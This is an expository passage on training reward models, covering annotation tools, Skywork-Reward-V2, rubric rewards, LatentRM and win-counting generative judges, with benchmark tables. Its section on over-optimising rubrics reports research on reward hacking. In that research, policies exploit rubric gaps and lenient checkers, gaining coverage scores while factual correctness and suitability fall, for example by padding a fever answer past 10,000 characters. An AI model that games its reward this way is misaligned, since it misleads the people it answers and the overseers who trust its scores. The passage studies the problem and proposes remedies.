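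Human checking helped most when annotators had tools and guidelines. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised an early reward model's average benchmark score from 71.0 to 71.4. When annotators also had search engines, other language models, a way to run code and written guidelines for each comparison, they raised it to 74.2. Two good responses may differ only in a fact or a line of code that a reader would have to look up or test, so quick judgements may be a poor guide to which is better.

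The developers then used the reward models to train two policies. The table gives averages over four chat benchmarks.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, earlier Skywork reward model | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, new reward model | 40.9 | 52.3 |
| Official chat version | 40.2 | 51.2 |

Both reward models in the table have eight billion parameters and a Llama backbone. Reinforcement learning with the earlier one left the Llama policy worse than it was after SFT, while the new one improved both the Llama policy and the policy from another model family. However, the reinforcement learning prompts came from the same pool as the reward model's comparisons, so this test did not include unfamiliar subjects.

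*Skywork-Reward-V2* also did not measure accuracy among the best responses separately. The closest evidence comes from best-of-n tests on five difficult tasks, where a larger n gives the reward model more good responses to choose from. Results kept improving as n grew for every model in the series, except one with 1.7 billion parameters on a test of graduate-level science.

Far fewer than 26 million comparisons may be enough. An early version with eight billion parameters overtook the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion, after training on about 290,000 curated comparisons. That is still 58 times the 5,000 from Gemini, and Zhang and colleagues point out that specialised fields such as medicine rarely have so much data.

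### Rubrics

Another approach is to write down what makes a response good. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight. A second language model, the checker, decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the score is

r(x, y) = Σ wᵢ · vᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and vᵢ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. A rubric can use a stronger model's responses without copying their style, because each criterion asks for something specific.

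Zhang and colleagues start with a rubric that GPT-4.1 writes from the prompt alone. They score a pool of responses with it, take the top two, and ask GPT-4.1 to add or sharpen criteria so that the rubric distinguishes the two responses. Each repetition makes the rubric more demanding.

One of their prompts asks for the likely diagnosis of a girl with pain at the inner corner of her eye, chills and double vision. Two answers correctly name a dangerous blood clot behind the eye, and both score 18 out of 20 on the first rubric. Only one says she needs urgent imaging. The refined rubric includes this point, and the answers score 25 and 22 out of 27. For the beach post, a rubric written from the prompt alone might leave out the weather. Comparing two strong summaries, only one of which says the weather will be bad for swimming, could add that criterion.

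The next table compares rubrics made in different ways. The first two columns give the share of pairs in which the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1, first for pairs of responses from Qwen3-8B and then for pairs from its weaker base model. The remaining columns give the trained policies' win rates against Qwen3-8B on four sets of prompts. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Stronger pairs | Weaker pairs | General | Chatbot Arena | Health | Finance |
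|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses | – | – | 35.9 | 29.6 | 25.8 | 26.0 |
| Rubric from the prompt alone | 40.3 | 66.2 | 31.3 | 29.7 | 21.7 | 37.2 |
| One pair from a weaker Gemini model | 42.2 | 67.9 | 33.5 | 32.8 | 22.4 | 39.1 |
| One pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.8 | 66.7 | 36.8 | 33.1 | 26.5 | 42.2 |
| Four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 68.9 | 38.7 | 34.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 |
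| Four pairs from a pool of 16 models | 47.9 | 69.8 | 39.7 | 35.1 | 34.4 | 49.6 |

Ties count as errors and rubrics often produce ties, so the accuracies below 50% are not worse than guessing. Refinement raised accuracy by up to nine points on the stronger pairs and by less than four on the weaker ones. Better rubrics generally produced better policies. The last two rows do not quite fit the theorem, because the more varied pool gave slightly lower accuracy on the stronger pairs but better policies.

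Policies trained with the best rubrics also did better against Qwen3-8B than the SFT policies on all four sets of prompts, although those trained with the rubric from the prompt alone did worse than SFT on two. The rubric-trained and SFT policies were not compared directly with each other. Every policy still lost to Qwen3-8B more often than it won, so probably none of them surpassed Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose responses served as the demonstrations.

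On the health prompts, the best rubrics outperformed the scalar head trained on both sets of comparisons, with a win rate of 34.4% versus 30.7% and a HealthBench score of 0.351 versus 0.303. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, which favours the rubrics in the win rates. HealthBench avoids that problem, but it also grades responses against lists of criteria, so it may favour policies trained to satisfy such lists.

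### Over-optimising a rubric

Written rubrics do not prevent over-optimisation. Zhang and colleagues found that in longer training runs, policies trained on the simpler rubrics peaked early and then got worse, while refined rubrics delayed the decline.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate errors by the checker from gaps in the rubric. They trained a seven-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong checker, and had three leading models regrade the responses. They then measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three models rejected. With the weak checker, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine during training. Often the rejected criterion required two things and the response contained only one. With the strong checker, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

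Even with the strong checker, the medical policy exploited gaps in the rubrics. Judges preferred its responses to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for including something. As Mahmoud and colleagues explain, it is easy to list what a good answer should contain but much harder to list every way an answer can go wrong.

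*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes part of the problem to adding up the scores for each criterion. In a sum, a reminder to drink fluids can add as many points as a correct decision about whether a patient needs emergency care, and the reminder is much easier to write. After a four-billion-parameter policy was trained on such sums, its score for covering the criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, about whether the answer suited the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the policy wrote more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

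The proposed remedy sorts the criteria into a few groups and gives credit for a group only if the response meets all of its criteria. Each group also has a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the credit. This raised the physicians' score to 36.8, and grouping the original criteria without rewriting them gave 34.9. Shortening the responses by 42% gave only 27.1, so length alone does not explain the loss. How the scores are combined therefore matters, but regrouping recovered well under half of the loss.

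SFT on example responses from the same rubric dataset did better in this test, with a physicians' score of 66.3. It covered the criteria about as well as training with the grouped rubric did, though the policy did worse on medical exam questions. Training on summed criteria was not always harmful, since on writing tasks two judges who saw no rubric almost always preferred the resulting policy to the untrained model.

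Checkers can also give credit when the required content is missing. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes responses that earn a high score on a criterion with empty assurances or generic safety advice. Without this undeserved credit, a training step can make a response less likely instead of more likely.

According to *Rubric Dropout* (2026), such problems show up as a growing gap between the training checker's scores and a stronger checker's. A checker that is always too generous by the same small amount cannot make this gap grow. Rubric dropout, the paper's method, leaves out randomly chosen criteria during training to reduce over-optimisation.

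### Reasoning before scoring

Reward models can also write an analysis of what is right or wrong with a response before they score it. A scalar head can then use any errors the analysis identifies, even if the backbone would not otherwise have carried information about them to the last token.

*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces LatentRM, which keeps the scalar head and adds a generator. It uses two copies of a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first copy, the generator, reads the prompt and all the candidate responses, then writes criteria and, for each response, an evaluation and a provisional mark. The second copy, a scalar-head reward model, reads the same text together with the evaluations. Its head computes each response's score from the hidden representation just before that response's written mark.

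The two copies are trained together. The scalar-head copy uses a Bradley–Terry loss extended to rankings of several responses. The generator's reward is the log probability that the scalar-head copy assigns to the correct ranking, so the generator learns to write evaluations that help with scoring, even when its own scores are wrong.

The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of LatentRM and a plain scalar head trained on the same data. The training data did not include RM-Bench or PPE Correctness, which is a set of difficult questions with correct and incorrect answers.

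| Test | Plain scalar head | LatentRM |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, overall | 75.7 | 82.8 |
| RM-Bench, Hard comparisons | 61.6 | 81.3 |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 71.1 | 90.9 |
| RM-Bench, code | 65.0 | 66.8 |
| PPE Correctness, overall | 65.8 | 72.1 |
| PPE Correctness, following instructions | 64.1 | 55.4 |

The improvement was largest in mathematics and on comparisons where the wrong answer is written in the more elaborate style. Code barely improved, and instruction-following accuracy fell by almost nine points. Part of the overall gain came from reasoning the starting model could already do, since the same Qwen model, prompted to evaluate responses without further training, scored 77.8% on RM-Bench and 67.2% on PPE Correctness. LatentRM also receives all the candidates together, while the plain scalar head receives them one at a time.

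In reinforcement learning, the policy trained with LatentRM beat the one trained with the plain scalar head 58.5% of the time after correcting for length. It beat the untrained policy 56.9% of the time, so training with the plain scalar head may not have improved the policy. Lee and colleagues ran each experiment once, with one model size.

Better training data can produce similar results without the reasoning. The four-billion-parameter model in the *Skywork-Reward-V2* series, which has a plain scalar head, scored 81.6% on RM-Bench and 74.7% on PPE Correctness. The comparison is rough because the two projects started from different Qwen versions and ran PPE Correctness differently. LatentRM learned from about 43,000 prompts, a tiny fraction of Skywork's data, but it must generate an evaluation every time it scores a response.

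Wang and colleagues remove the scalar head. Their generative reward model reasons about two responses and picks the better one, and their method, ranking-based reward construction, scores each response by counting its wins. The model can compare a response with the policy's other responses to the same prompt, or with a fixed set of responses from a reference model, called anchors. To reduce random errors, it can judge each pair several times and take a majority vote.

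They compared this with a scalar head trained on the same 40,500 preferences. The reward models and the Llama policy each had eight billion parameters. The last row shows results with anchors and eight votes per comparison.

| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | MATH | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 27.4 | 6.4 | 38.8 | 55.4 |
| Scalar head | 33.2 | 7.4 | 42.0 | 52.7 |
| Generative model, probability as score | 35.8 | 7.8 | 41.2 | 51.4 |
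| Generative model, counting wins | 41.3 | 11.2 | 48.6 | 56.9 |

Counting wins gave the best result on all four benchmarks. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test chat and use language models as judges, while MATH and MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, have known answers. Using the probability of the model's verdict as the score did little or no better than the scalar head, so most of the improvement came from how the method turned judgements into rewards. The generative model was also trained on people's written explanations of their preferences, which were not used to train the scalar head.

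This reasoning takes a lot of compute. With eight sampled responses, eight anchors and eight votes, each prompt requires 512 written judgements, while a scalar head requires none. Reasoning also doesn't guarantee a better policy, as Raychev and colleagues found with their story-writing judges.

Anchors also limit what the score can distinguish, because two responses that both beat every anchor get the same score, even if one is much better. The anchors come from a fixed model, so this should happen more often as the policy improves. Comparing the policy's own responses with each other avoids the problem, because the best of them can still win more comparisons than the others.
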